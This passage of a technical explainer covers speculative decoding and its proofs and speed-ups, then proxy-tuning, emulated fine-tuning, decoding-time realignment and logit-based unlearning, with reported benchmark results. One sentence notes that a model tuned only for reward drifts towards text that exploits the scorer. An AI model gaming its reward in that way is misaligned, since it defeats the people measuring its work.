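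3. Keep the guesses up to the first mismatch.

In their illustration, the guesses are "in", "the" and "bus". The model's top choice after "in the" is "car", so the program keeps only "in the", the same two tokens greedy decoding would have chosen, and starts the next round from there. The checking pass also computes new guesses at every position, including the one where the next round begins, so each round needs only one run of the model.

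The guesses were weak at first, because each extra layer predicts its token without knowing the tokens in between. With the original parameters frozen, the model kept fewer than two tokens per round on average in English-German translation. Stern and colleagues then trained the whole model for the new task on translations generated by another model, and the average rose to 4.95 with k = 10. The fastest version, with k = 8, ran 3.3 times as fast as greedy decoding, but BLEU fell from 29.1 to 27.9. For enlarging small images, the speed-up reached 4.0.

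The check ensures that the output matches the greedy output of the *retrained* model, so quality could fall even though every kept token passed. It also applies only to greedy decoding, while most systems sample.

### The speculative sampling algorithm

Two groups independently removed both limits. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias first released *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023) in November 2022, and Chen and colleagues followed in February 2023. Both methods use an ordinary small language model as the draft, so the target model needs no retraining. The name comes from speculative execution in processor design, where a chip predicts which branch a program will take, starts work on it, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong.

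Sampling makes the check harder. One could draw a token from p, keep the drafted token if the two match, and otherwise use the token from p. *Trees from Marginals* (2026) calls this method naive verification. The output would follow p, but the method rejects good drafts. *Looking back at speculative decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) gives the example of two models that both choose uniformly among the numbers from 1 to 100. Their draws match only once in a hundred times, even though the draft model is perfect. In general, the chance of a match is Σ p(v) × q(v).

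Speculative sampling compares the probabilities that the two models give to the drafted token. With draft length γ, one round goes as follows:

1. Sample γ tokens one after another from the draft model, and store q at each position.
2. Run the target model once on the prefix plus all drafted tokens. This gives p at γ + 1 positions, one before each drafted token and one after the last.
3. Go through the drafted tokens from left to right and keep each token v with probability min(1, p(v) / q(v)).
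4. At the first rejection, discard that token and everything after it, and sample a replacement from the correction distribution r(v) = max(0, p(v) − q(v)) / Σ max(0, p(u) − q(u)), with the sum running over every token u in the vocabulary.
5. If no token was rejected, sample one more from p at the last position.

A round therefore produces between 1 and γ + 1 tokens. The algorithm must discard the tokens after a rejection because they depend on the rejected token.

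The program always keeps a drafted token if the draft model's probability for it, q, is no higher than the target model's, p. If q is twice p, the program keeps the token half the time. After a rejection, it samples a replacement in proportion to p − q from the tokens for which p is higher than q. Contrastive decoding also subtracts a small model's predictions from a large one's, but it subtracts the logarithms of the probabilities. Speculative sampling uses the difference only after a rejection, which happens just often enough for the final tokens to follow the target model's distribution.

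### Why the output follows the target model

Write a for the probability that the program keeps a drafted token. It can output a given token v in two ways.

In the first, the draft model proposes v and the program keeps it. The probability of this is

q(v) × min(1, p(v) / q(v)) = min(p(v), q(v)).

Summing over all tokens gives a = Σ min(p(u), q(u)).

In the second, the program rejects the drafted token, with probability 1 − a, and then draws v from r. The numerator of r, max(0, p(v) − q(v)), is the same as p(v) − min(p(v), q(v)). Summed over the vocabulary this is 1 − a, so the denominator of r equals the probability of a rejection. The two cancel, and the second way has probability

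(1 − a) × r(v) = p(v) − min(p(v), q(v)).

Adding the two ways gives p(v).

Suppose p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

| Token | p | q | Chance of keeping it, if drafted | Drafted and kept | Correction r | Added after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
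| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

The draft model proposes A too often, so the program rejects A two of every seven times it is proposed and replaces it with B or C. Overall, the program keeps 80% of drafts, while naive verification would keep 43% (0.35 + 0.06 + 0.02).

The proof holds for any draft distribution q. Each token follows p given the tokens before it, so by the chain rule the whole text follows the target model's distribution. A bad draft model slows generation but cannot affect quality. In averages and products of models, by contrast, every component affects the result.

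The two models must share a vocabulary for this comparison, and the program needs the full distributions of both because the correction subtracts one from the other. To use temperature or truncation, the program first applies them to both models' distributions, and p then stands for the target's adjusted distribution. Under greedy decoding, p puts all its probability on one token, so the rule keeps a drafted token only if it matches that one, as blockwise parallel decoding does. Beam search needs a more elaborate procedure, which Leviathan and colleagues sketched but did not test.

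Speculative decoding can produce different text from ordinary decoding even though the distribution is the same, because the two methods use random numbers differently. Chen and colleagues add that the guarantee holds only within the numerical precision of the hardware. Scoring five tokens together leads to slightly different rounding from scoring them one by one. Even with greedy decoding, this can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and therefore the text that follows.

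### The acceptance rate and its upper limit

The smaller of two numbers is half of their sum minus half of their difference, so

Σ min(p(v), q(v)) = 1 − ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|.

The last term is the total variation distance, so the probability of keeping a drafted token is one minus this distance, which is 0.2 in the example. *TVP* (2026) points out that, when training a draft model, lowering the total variation distance at a given prefix is the same as raising the chance that the next drafted token is kept. KL divergence is only a rough guide to that chance.

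No other rule can keep more drafts if it gets a single drafted token and its output must follow p. The probability that the draft model proposes v and the program also outputs v is at most q(v), the probability of proposing v, and at most p(v), the probability of outputting it. Speculative sampling reaches the smaller of these limits, min(p(v), q(v)), for every token at once. Sun, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *SpecTr*, identify the rule as what statisticians call a maximal coupling. Classical rejection sampling keeps fewer drafts because it accepts v with probability p(v) / (M × q(v)), where M is the largest ratio of p to q for any token. In the example M is 2, so it would keep only half the drafts.

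Yin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm*, extended the result to whole texts. They showed that the expected number of rejections equals the total variation distance between the models at each position, averaged over prefixes drawn from the target model and summed over all positions. They also proved that no rule that accepts or rejects tokens one at a time and preserves the target's distribution has fewer expected rejections. In a simulation with texts of 50 tokens, the formula predicted 16.41 rejections, and the average over 5,000 runs converged to that number.

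Judging several tokens together gets around this limit. Suppose the only tokens are A and B, and at every position the target model gives A a probability of 1/3 and B 2/3, while the draft model has these reversed. The token-by-token rule rejects a drafted A half the time. But the pair AB has a probability of 2/9 under both models, so it never needs to be rejected. With two drafted tokens, the standard rule keeps an average of 10/9 tokens per round. Block verification, introduced in *Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding* (Sun, Mendlovic and colleagues, 2024), keeps 11/9. A rule that used the probabilities of all possible pairs would keep 12/9, but the program only has the distributions along the path it drafted.

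Block verification also preserves the target's distribution, and on average it never produces fewer tokens per round than token-by-token verification. In tests with Google's PaLM 2 models, it made generation 5 to 8% faster. This improvement is small, so the token-by-token rule still gives a good estimate of the speedup one draft sequence can deliver.

*Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light* (2025) proves an upper bound on the speed-up of any deterministic speculative algorithm. The bound depends on the entropy of the target model's output (how unpredictable it is) and on how many tokens the hardware can check in parallel.

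### Tokens per pass and the speed-up

Let α be the acceptance rate, the average probability that the program keeps a drafted token, and assume that each token survives independently of the others. Every round produces a first token. It produces a second only if the first draft survives, which has probability α, a third only if the first two survive, with probability α², and so on up to γ + 1 tokens. The expected number of tokens per pass of the target model is therefore

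1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α).

For α = 0.8 and γ = 5, this is 3.69.

Drafting takes time as well. Let c be the time for one run of the draft model divided by the time for one run of the target. A round then takes as long as 1 + γc ordinary steps, provided that checking γ + 1 tokens takes no longer than producing one. The speed-up is

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / [(1 − α)(1 + γc)].

At c = 0 this is again 3.69, and at c = 0.05 it is 3.69 / 1.25 = 2.95. *SpecForge* (2026), a framework for training draft models, still uses these two formulas. The next table keeps α at 0.8 and varies the draft length.

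| Draft length γ | Tokens per pass (speed-up at c = 0) | Speed-up at c = 0.05 | Arithmetic in the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 1.11× |
| 3 | 2.95 | 2.57 | 1.36× |
| 5 | 3.69 | 2.95 | 1.63× |
| 8 | 4.33 | 3.09 | 2.08× |
| 12 | 4.73 | 2.95 | 2.75× |

Each extra drafted token adds less to the speed-up, because it counts only if all earlier ones are accepted. At c = 0.05 the best draft length is 8, beyond which the extra drafting time outweighs the gain. Drafting even one token helps whenever α is greater than c, with a speed-up of (1 + α) / (1 + c). If the program rejects every drafted token, each round still produces one token, so the target model never runs more often than it would without drafts. The only loss is the drafting time, which adds 25% for γ = 5 and c = 0.05.

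The last column gives the price in arithmetic. The target model processes γ + 1 tokens per round, and the work on rejected ones goes to waste. Its arithmetic per finished token therefore grows by a factor of

(γ + 1)(1 − α) / (1 − α^(γ+1)),

and the draft model's own operations come on top. Meanwhile the processor reads the target's parameters only once per round, so at γ = 5 these reads fall by a factor of 3.69. Speculative decoding exchanges memory traffic, which is scarce, for arithmetic, which usually isn't.

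Speculative decoding stops saving time when the hardware has no spare arithmetic capacity. A busy server handles many requests in one pass, so each parameter it reads is already used for many tokens. Once arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, the speed-up falls to roughly the number of tokens accepted per step divided by γ + 1, according to *SpecSearch* (2026). With the figures above, that is 3.69 / 6 = 0.61, which is slower than ordinary decoding. Real servers often fall between these extremes. *SpecPilot* (2026) reports that the speed-up in one recent system fell from 3.40 with a single request to 1.89 with 24.

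Checking also takes longer for models with mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Different drafted tokens can use different experts, so a longer draft means reading more parameters from memory. Amankulov and Mamatin (2026), in *The Limits of Speculation*, timed more than 900,000 rounds of such a model and found that the number of distinct experts used was the best single predictor of checking time.

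The assumption of independence is also a simplification. Some text is easy to predict, such as a phrase repeated from the question, while the very next word may require a calculation. Leviathan and colleagues estimate that decoding could be up to 60% faster than with a fixed draft length if the program always drafted only as many tokens as would be accepted.

### The first experiments

The original experiments used ordinary small models as drafts, and purpose-built draft models have since been much faster. Leviathan and colleagues accelerated T5-XXL, an encoder-decoder model with 11 billion parameters, on a single Google TPU v4 chip handling one request at a time. The draft models were smaller members of the same family: T5-small (77 million parameters), T5-base (250 million) and T5-large (800 million). The results for English-German translation follow, with the formula's predicted speed-up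 next to the measured one.

| Draft model | Decoding | γ | α | c | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | greedy | 7 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| T5-base | greedy | 7 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| T5-large | greedy | 7 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| T5-small | sampling | 7 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| T5-base | sampling | 5 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| T5-large | sampling | 3 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

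Decoding was fastest with the smallest draft model in both settings. T5-large has ten times as many parameters as T5-small but raised the acceptance rate by less than 0.1, and the extra drafting time far outweighed this gain. Speed-ups with T5-small were slightly lower for summarising news articles, at 3.1 for greedy decoding and 2.3 for sampling. The predicted speed-ups were roughly right but missed by up to 0.8. Leviathan and colleagues attributed the larger errors to the independence assumption and to differences in how well their code and the baseline's had been optimised.

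They also measured acceptance rates for models that they did not accelerate. For LaMDA, a dialogue model with 137 billion parameters, the acceptance rate under sampling was 0.57 with a 100-million-parameter draft model and 0.74 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Even a bigram model, which looks up the next token from the previous one in a table, had an acceptance rate of about 0.2 for translation. Because it takes almost no compute, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.25 with γ = 3. This speed-up is calculated rather than measured, and it depends on the task, since a bigram model's acceptance rate on general English text was only 0.05.

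Chen and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that took 14.1 milliseconds per token running on 16 TPU v4 chips. Choosing the draft model was harder here. A 7-billion-parameter model of an existing type took 5 milliseconds per token on 4 chips, and spreading it over 16 made it slower because the chips had to exchange more messages. So they trained a 4-billion-parameter draft model that was almost as wide as Chinchilla but had 8 layers instead of 80. It took 1.8 milliseconds per token on the same 16 chips.

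| Task, with γ = 4 | Score without drafts | Score with drafts | Time per token | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum), nucleus sampling | 0.112 | 0.114 | 7.52 ms | 1.92 |
| News summaries (XSum), greedy | 0.157 | 0.156 | 7.00 ms | 2.01 |
| Programming (HumanEval), nucleus sampling | 45.1% | 47.0% | 5.73 ms | 2.46 |

The summary scores measure overlap with reference summaries. The programming scores differ by about three problems out of 164. Small differences like these are expected between two sets of random samples. The proof is much stronger evidence than these scores that quality stays the same.

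Speculative decoding sped up code more than prose. Each round consists of one run of Chinchilla plus four draft steps and takes about 21.3 milliseconds. At 5.73 milliseconds per token, a round of code produces about 3.7 tokens out of a possible five, compared with about 2.8 for sampled summaries. By the formula, these correspond to acceptance rates of roughly 0.85 and 0.71. Chen and colleagues suggest that code contains many stock phrases, such as the opening of a loop over a list, which a small model can easily guess. They also ran the code task at a temperature of 0.8, which sharpens both models' distributions.

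With speculative decoding, Chinchilla generated code and greedy summaries faster than the hardware could have read the model's parameters from memory once per token, which is the speed limit for any method that generates one token at a time. Longer drafts did not always help. Sampled summaries were fastest with three drafted tokens, and longer drafts made the time per text less predictable, which matters for services that promise a maximum waiting time. By December 2024, Google was using the method in several products, including the AI-written overviews in its search engine, according to "Looking back at speculative decoding".

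## Proxy-tuning: giving a large model the tuning of a small one

Proxy-tuning uses small models to imitate a large model that nobody has trained, whereas speculative decoding uses a small model to speed up a large one that already exists. The developer has a large base model, a small base model and a tuned version of the small one, and wants the text that the large model would produce after the same tuning. Proxy-tuning combines the three with the DExperts rule, using the small tuned model as the expert and its untuned version as the anti-expert. Unlike in DExperts, this choice of models gives the rule a target distribution, which is derived from how tuning changes a model.

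### The reward behind a tuned model

A model tuned only for reward drifts towards text that exploits the scorer. Developers therefore penalise it for moving away from its starting point, and maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β D(π‖p).

Here x is a prompt, y is a complete response drawn from the tuned model π, r is its reward, and p is the model before tuning. The number β sets the price of each unit of KL divergence. The best possible distribution is the target of reward-guided decoding, with λ = 1/β:

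π(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses. To prove this, call the right-hand side q. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(q/p) + β log Z, and with this substitution the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β D(π‖q).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals q.

Reward-guided decoding starts from a reward and looks for the distribution. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, used the formula in the opposite direction. Given a tuned model π and its base p, they define the implicit reward

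r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / p(y | x)].

Inserting this into the formula returns π, so every tuned model, including one that only learned to imitate example answers, is the optimum for some reward. The result is an identity, since multiplying p by π/p always gives π, but it separates the tuned model into two factors, p for what the base model predicts and π/p for what tuning changed.

### Moving the ratio to a larger model

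Emulated fine-tuning, as Mitchell and colleagues call their method, takes the two factors from models of different sizes:

q(y | x) ∝ p_large(y | x) × π_small(y | x) / p_small(y | x).

The penalty β drops out because exp(r/β) equals the ratio, so there is no steering strength to choose. In practice, the program applies the formula to each next token and renormalises, which only approximates the distribution over whole responses.

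Suppose a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model has learned to answer with a place but lacks the information to pick the right one. The large base model has that information but tends to continue with the year. The example comes from Mitchell and colleagues, but the numbers are invented.

| Token | Large base | Small tuned | Small base | Tuned / base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
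| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Paris | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 1.92 | 0.84 |
| Boston | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.13 |

The ratio removes the year and barely changes the relative probabilities of the two cities, so their order depends on the large model's knowledge. Neither the large base model nor the small tuned model would have ranked "Paris" first on its own.

The algebra justifies the ratio but not its transfer to the large model. The formula gives the true tuned large model only if tuning would have multiplied the large model's probabilities by the same factors as the small model's, which means shifting its logits in the same way. This condition fails if, for example, the large base model already tends to answer with a place, because it then needs less correction than the small one but gets the full shift. And if tuning taught the small model to admit ignorance on some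 subject, the ratio will also push a large model that knows the answer to admit ignorance.

*UCD* (2025), which uses the same kind of formula to make models forget, states a weaker assumption. The small models' token preferences must have the same direction as the large models', but their size may differ by a factor between two constants, c₁ and c₂. Values of λ between 1/c₂ and 1/c₁ then approximately reach the target. If the small pair exaggerates every shift by a factor of two, λ should be 0.5. λ = 1 is the natural default, but no theorem guarantees that it is right for a particular pair of sizes.

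### What scale adds to each stage of training

Mitchell and colleagues first used the formula to study what models gain from more pretraining and what they gain from tuning at a larger scale. "Up-scaling" combines a large base model with the ratio from a small pair, as above, while "down-scaling" combines a small base model with the ratio from a large pair. Down-scaling completes the comparison but has no practical use, since anyone who can run it could run the large tuned model instead.

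They tested three model families, with small models of 7 billion parameters and large base models of 65 billion (Llama 1), 70 billion (Llama 2) and 180 billion (Falcon). The prompts were 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and estimated how likely a critical user was to be satisfied with it. Up-scaling closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large tuned models, while down-scaling did more for helpfulness. This supports the common belief that models acquire facts in pretraining and learn how to present them in tuning.

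The evidence on factual accuracy depends on GPT-4 as a fact-checker. In a test on 100 answers, GPT-4 found errors in about half, but it agreed with crowd workers on whether an answer contained any error only 61% of the time, not much better than guessing. Mitchell and colleagues checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. The crowd workers may therefore have been less accurate than GPT-4, but the check was small and the researchers were evaluating a fact-checker used in their own study.

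DExperts and contrastive decoding both need to cut the candidate list before combining models, but emulated fine-tuning seems to work without this step. One test ignored the ratio of the large to the small base model for every token outside the small tuned model's nucleus. Errors per answer fell from 0.300 to 0.289 with a nucleus of 0.95 but rose to 0.352 with a nucleus of 0.9, and helpfulness hardly changed. A likely reason the cut isn't needed is that the expert started as a copy of the anti-expert, so the two still give most rare tokens similar probabilities and their errors cancel.

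### Proxy-tuning Llama 2

Three months later, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, presented the same formula as a practical substitute for tuning and tested it on standard benchmarks. They write it with logits:

q = softmax(z + z⁺ − z⁻),

where z comes from the large base model, z⁺ from the small tuned model and z⁻ from the small untuned one. This is DExperts at λ = 1. The three models must share a vocabulary, and the large model's owner has to reveal its logits but not its parameters.

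The sum can also be grouped as z⁺ + (z − z⁻). In this reading, the small tuned model writes the text, and the contrast between the large and small base models corrects it with what the large one learned from its greater size. Contrastive decoding uses the same contrast, but here it is added to a third model. The two readings are numerically identical but suggest different baselines. The first suggests measuring how far the large base model has moved towards its tuned version, while the second suggests measuring what the large model adds to the small tuned model, which the developer already has.

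The main experiment used the chat version of Llama 2 7B as the expert and the untuned 7B model as the anti-expert, and applied the difference to the untuned 70B model. AlpacaFarm consists of open-ended instructions, and GPT-4 compares the answers with those of an older OpenAI model. In ToxiGen, the model is given a list of hateful statements to continue, and lower scores are better. The last column is the improvement over the 70B base model divided by the improvement from direct tuning.

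| Test | 7B chat | 70B base | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen, share toxic | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

Liu, Han and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closes 88% of the gap on average (the scores in the table give 87%). For the 13B model, the figure is 91%.

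This average overstates how well the method works. Untuned models fail at AlpacaFarm and ToxiGen mainly because they don't behave like assistants, and almost any chat model fixes that. By the same calculation, the 7B chat model on its own closes 76% of the gap between the two 70B models. On GSM8K, which requires several steps of reasoning, proxy-tuning closes barely half the gap. Measured from the 7B chat model's score, it covers 31% of the distance to the 70B chat model's score on GSM8K and 27% on the multiple-choice questions. The large model does contribute, since the combination beats the 7B chat model on every benchmark except ToxiGen, where both score zero. But proxy-tuning misses most of the reasoning ability that direct tuning gets out of a 70B model.

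Proxy-tuning beat direct tuning only on the open-ended answers in TruthfulQA, where more of its answers were truthful (92.3% against 85.8%) and slightly fewer were informative (92.8% against 93.8%). Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that changing a model's parameters can damage its knowledge, while guiding it during decoding leaves that knowledge intact. But when the same questions were multiple-choice, the proxy-tuned model scored nine points lower than the directly tuned one, which is evidence against this explanation. If the proxy-tuned model gave more cautious open-ended answers, that would explain both results.

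The analysis of individual tokens fits the idea that the offset mainly carries style and procedure. With the 13B model, proxy-tuning changed the top-ranked token at 13.5% of positions on GSM8K and 24.6% on ToxiGen, most often near the start of an answer. In equations, it raised the probability of the chosen token by 0.131 on the left-hand side, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right, where it gives the result. On TruthfulQA, it promoted phrases such as "is a common myth". Applying the offset only to the first few tokens didn't work well, because the base model soon went back to repeating itself endlessly.

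Unlike the base model and the anti-expert, the expert received its prompts in chat format and, on TruthfulQA, a system prompt asking for honest answers. The offset therefore includes the effect of the prompt as well as tuning, which complicates the comparison with the base model.

### Code, trivia and arithmetic

The chat experiment transfers general behaviour, but Liu, Han and colleagues also tried to transfer particular skills. For code, the expert was a Llama 2 7B model that its developer, Meta, had trained further on a large amount of code. The code scores give the chance that at least one of ten attempts solves a problem. For trivia and arithmetic, they tuned their own experts on the training questions of TriviaQA and GSM8K. The rows marked LoRA belong to a comparison with small adapters, discussed below.

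| Model | HumanEval (code) | DS-1000 (code) | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B expert | 68.9 | 53.6 | 55.8 | 40.6 |
| 13B base | 33.7 | 26.2 | 36.8 | 6.6 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 65.7 | 42.8 | 55.9 | 43.9 |
| 13B with LoRA | not run | not run | 66.0 | 32.4 |
| 13B fully tuned | 78.6 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 51.0 |
| 70B base | 62.0 | 43.9 | 45.2 | 9.6 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 70.7 | 50.6 | 62.7 | 53.9 |
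| 70B with LoRA | not run | not run | 75.3 | 63.0 |
| 70B fully tuned | 89.2 | 67.6 | 63.1 | 67.9 |

On code, the combination beat the large base model in all four cases but the 7B expert in only one. On DS-1000 with the 13B model, it scored almost eleven points below the expert. Anyone who has the code expert would do better to run it alone, which also takes less compute. Liu, Han and colleagues explain this with the second reading of the formula: the contrast between two general-purpose base models adds little to a model that already specialises in code. The first reading suggests a related explanation. Long training on code gives the small model new knowledge, so there is less reason to expect the same change in a large model than when tuning only alters how a model presents what it knows.

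The task experts transferred better, and the combination with the 70B model beat the 7B expert by 7 points on TriviaQA and 13 on GSM8K. More than 99.7% of the proxy-tuned answers also ended like the training answers, with four hash signs and the result, which an untuned model would hardly ever write. Unlike DExperts, proxy-tuning doesn't truncate first, so a large enough offset can promote a token that is extremely unlikely under the base model.

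### Compared with a small adapter

Developers with access to a model's parameters can instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small matrices inserted into its layers. This needs fewer resources than full tuning. In the table, LoRA beats proxy-tuning in three of four cases, by 9 to 13 points, while proxy-tuning wins on GSM8K with the 13B model, by 11.5 points. LoRA also beats full tuning on TriviaQA. Liu, Han and colleagues suspect that LoRA works well when the training answers resemble what the model would have written anyway, as short trivia answers do, and less well with the peculiar format of GSM8K.

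Proxy-tuning needs less training than tuning the large model directly, because it trains only the small one. On the same four A100 GPUs, tuning the 7B expert took 30 hours for TriviaQA and 2.6 hours for GSM8K. LoRA took 34 and 3.8 hours for the 13B model, and 459 and 39 hours for the 70B model.

Proxy-tuning saves training time but slows generation. When the three models ran one after another, it took about 2.4 times as long as a tuned model at 13B and 1.5 times as long at 70B. A 512-token response from the 70B model took 88 seconds instead of 56 on five A100s. At that rate, the extra generation time cancels the training time saved on GSM8K after roughly 3,300 such responses, and the time saved on TriviaQA after roughly 38,000. Serving many requests together would change these numbers. Running the three models in parallel makes generation about as fast as with a single tuned model, but requires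 three chips instead of one.

On this evidence, LoRA is therefore the better choice if the parameters are available and the model will be used heavily. Proxy-tuning makes sense when the model's owner releases logits but not parameters (Liu, Han and colleagues also tried a very restricted version on GPT-3.5), when a developer has the resources to run a large model but not to train it, or when one small expert can be used with several large models.

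### Changing the strength of alignment after training

The implicit reward is also useful without any transfer between sizes. Suppose a developer has tuned a model with penalty β and wonders whether a different penalty would have worked better. Normally this means training again for each value. Since exp(λr/β) is the same as exp(r/β) raised to the power λ, the optimum for the penalty β/λ is

π_new(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^(1−λ) × π(y | x)^λ,

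where p is the model before this tuning and π is the tuned one. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, proved this and turned it into a decoding method that computes (1 − λ) times the old model's logits plus λ times the tuned model's.

At λ = 0 we get the old model, and at λ = 1 the tuned one. Suppose the old model refuses a dangerous request with probability 0.2 and the tuned model refuses it with probability 0.8. Tuning has then multiplied the odds of a refusal by 16. At λ = 0.5 the factor is 4, and the model refuses half the time. At λ = 2 the factor is 256, and the model refuses 98.5% of the time, as if it had been trained with half the penalty.

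This result needs no assumption about model sizes, but it does assume that training reached the optimum. Generation also works token by token again, so Liu, Guo and colleagues compared the blends with models they had retrained. In a controlled test, a small summarisation model earned a reward only for summaries within a fixed range of lengths. Blended and retrained models received similar rewards and produced summaries of similar length. In a second test, models summarised Reddit posts, and Google's PaLM 2 judged 1,000 summaries from each model. Results from the blends suggested that the original penalty of 0.1 was too high, and retraining confirmed this.

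High values of λ eventually break the text. Asked how to make a fake credit card, the 7-billion-parameter chat model Zephyr gave instructions at λ = 0, advised against it at λ = 1, and ran words together in its warnings at λ = 10. A model trained to rewrite arguments without adding anything to them made up details at very low λ, did the job well at λ = 2, and at λ = 5 copied the arguments word for word among stray characters. Copying at high λ is what one would expect from a model with too small a penalty. The stray characters appear because extrapolating beyond the tuned model also magnifies its errors on rare tokens.

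The method doubles memory and decoding time. Liu, Guo and colleagues therefore also recommend using it to find a good λ, then retraining once with the penalty β/λ and serving only the retrained model. Averaging the two models' parameters would also avoid the extra memory and time, but it gave worse results.

The theorem also implies that raising the small pair's ratio to the power λ in proxy-tuning transfers the reward of a small model tuned with penalty β/λ. When Liu, Han and colleagues varied λ from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA, truthfulness rose with λ, but the share of informative answers peaked at λ = 0.4. This is probably because stronger tuning makes a model decline to answer more questions.

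*DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the blend to diffusion models, which generate an image in many denoising steps. Computing the blend for the finished image would require summing over all intermediate versions, so the method applies it at every step instead. Values of λ between 0 and 1 were the most stable and gave the best results.

### Several rewards at once

GenARM balances several goals by multiplying in one reward model for each. A developer can combine tuned models in a similar way, with one model per goal. Let π₁, π₂ and so on be models tuned from the same base p, each for its own reward and with the same penalty β, and let the weights w₁, w₂ … sum to one. The optimum for the weighted sum of the rewards is

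p × (π₁/p)^w₁ × (π₂/p)^w₂ × … / Z.

The total exponent of p is 1 − (w₁ + w₂ + …), which is zero, so the base model drops out and only a weighted product of the tuned models remains. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, call this method multi-objective decoding. The derivation gives a reason for using a weighted geometric mean by showing that it maximises a weighted reward in this setting. If training used a penalty other than the KL divergence, the same reasoning would lead to a different formula.

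The main alternative is to average the models' parameters using the same weights. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single model, but the method only works for closely related models. Shi and colleagues also prove that for most penalties, including the KL divergence, the optimum need not be an average of the parameters. With three versions of Llama 2 7B, tuned for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, combining the models at decoding time with equal weights gave 12.8% more total reward than parameter averaging.

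Retraining for a particular balance still did better at combining harmlessness with humour, and slightly better in a safety test. The comparison also relies on automatic reward models, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a high reward alone does not prove that the text is good.

The weights must sum to one, but they can be negative. A negative weight steers the output away from a goal, much as an anti-expert does. Another experiment combined two tuned models with 13 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The best weights brought toxicity on ToxiGen close to zero and improved three measures of code and reasoning by 8 to 33%. The derivation doesn't cover this case because the models didn't share a base.

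Mitchell and colleagues had already mixed two goals by weighting the implicit rewards of two 7B models, one helpful and one harmless. When they applied the mixture to a 70B base model, it became more helpful at the same level of harm. Here the base model stays in the formula because the experts started from a different model.

### Making a model forget

A language model asked in 2025 to pick shares for 2015 may have learned in training how those shares did, which is a problem for researchers testing an investment strategy on past data. Retraining the model on older text would solve this but is too expensive. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias in LLMs*, suppress the knowledge with two small models. They tune one on the information to forget and the other on information to keep, and add λ times the difference (keep minus forget) to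 the large model's logits. A second version bans the k tokens that the "forget" model scores highest relative to the "keep" model. *Divergence Decoding* (2026), a longer paper named after the method, defines the target as the model one would get by training from scratch on the retained data only.

On a standard unlearning test with news articles, the method matched or beat earlier ones at removing content while keeping other abilities. Even when the small models were trigram models, which take almost no compute to run, it removed memorised passages well. It did slightly worse on questions about the content, succeeding mostly when a question resembled the text. Merchant and Levy searched for the best λ between 5 and 30 for the trigram models, but between 0.5 and 1.5 for neural ones. This matches UCD's weaker assumption, that small models predict the direction of the shift correctly but not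 its size.

They also asked Gemma 3 27B which companies a named firm might buy in the following year, using real takeovers that the model had memorised. The method significantly reduced how often the model named the actual target. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 77.9% to 77.6% with the logit version and to 75.1% with a ban on 250 tokens. The test somewhat favoured the method because it left out every takeover that the small Gemma 3 4B also knew. In those cases, further tuning would have changed the small model's predictions less.

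The two small models must also predict answers in the same format as the large one. Suppose the large model is writing a numbered list and is about to name a company after "1.". If the small models predict a stock-market ticker or a bullet point there, the difference between their predictions carries little information about the company. If only one of them predicts the large model's format, the difference mostly reflects format and can produce strange output. DExperts has the same weakness when its two experts come from different domains. Merchant and Levy addressed the format problem by training the small models on questions and answers that the large model had written, which adds a step for every new model.

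A large model with N parameters and two small ones with n each use 2(N + 2n) operations per token, compared with 2N for the large model alone. The increase is about 30% for the Gemma models. The knowledge remains in the large model's parameters, however. This doesn't matter for testing an investment strategy, but it would for deleting private data before releasing a model.

### Transferring long reasoning

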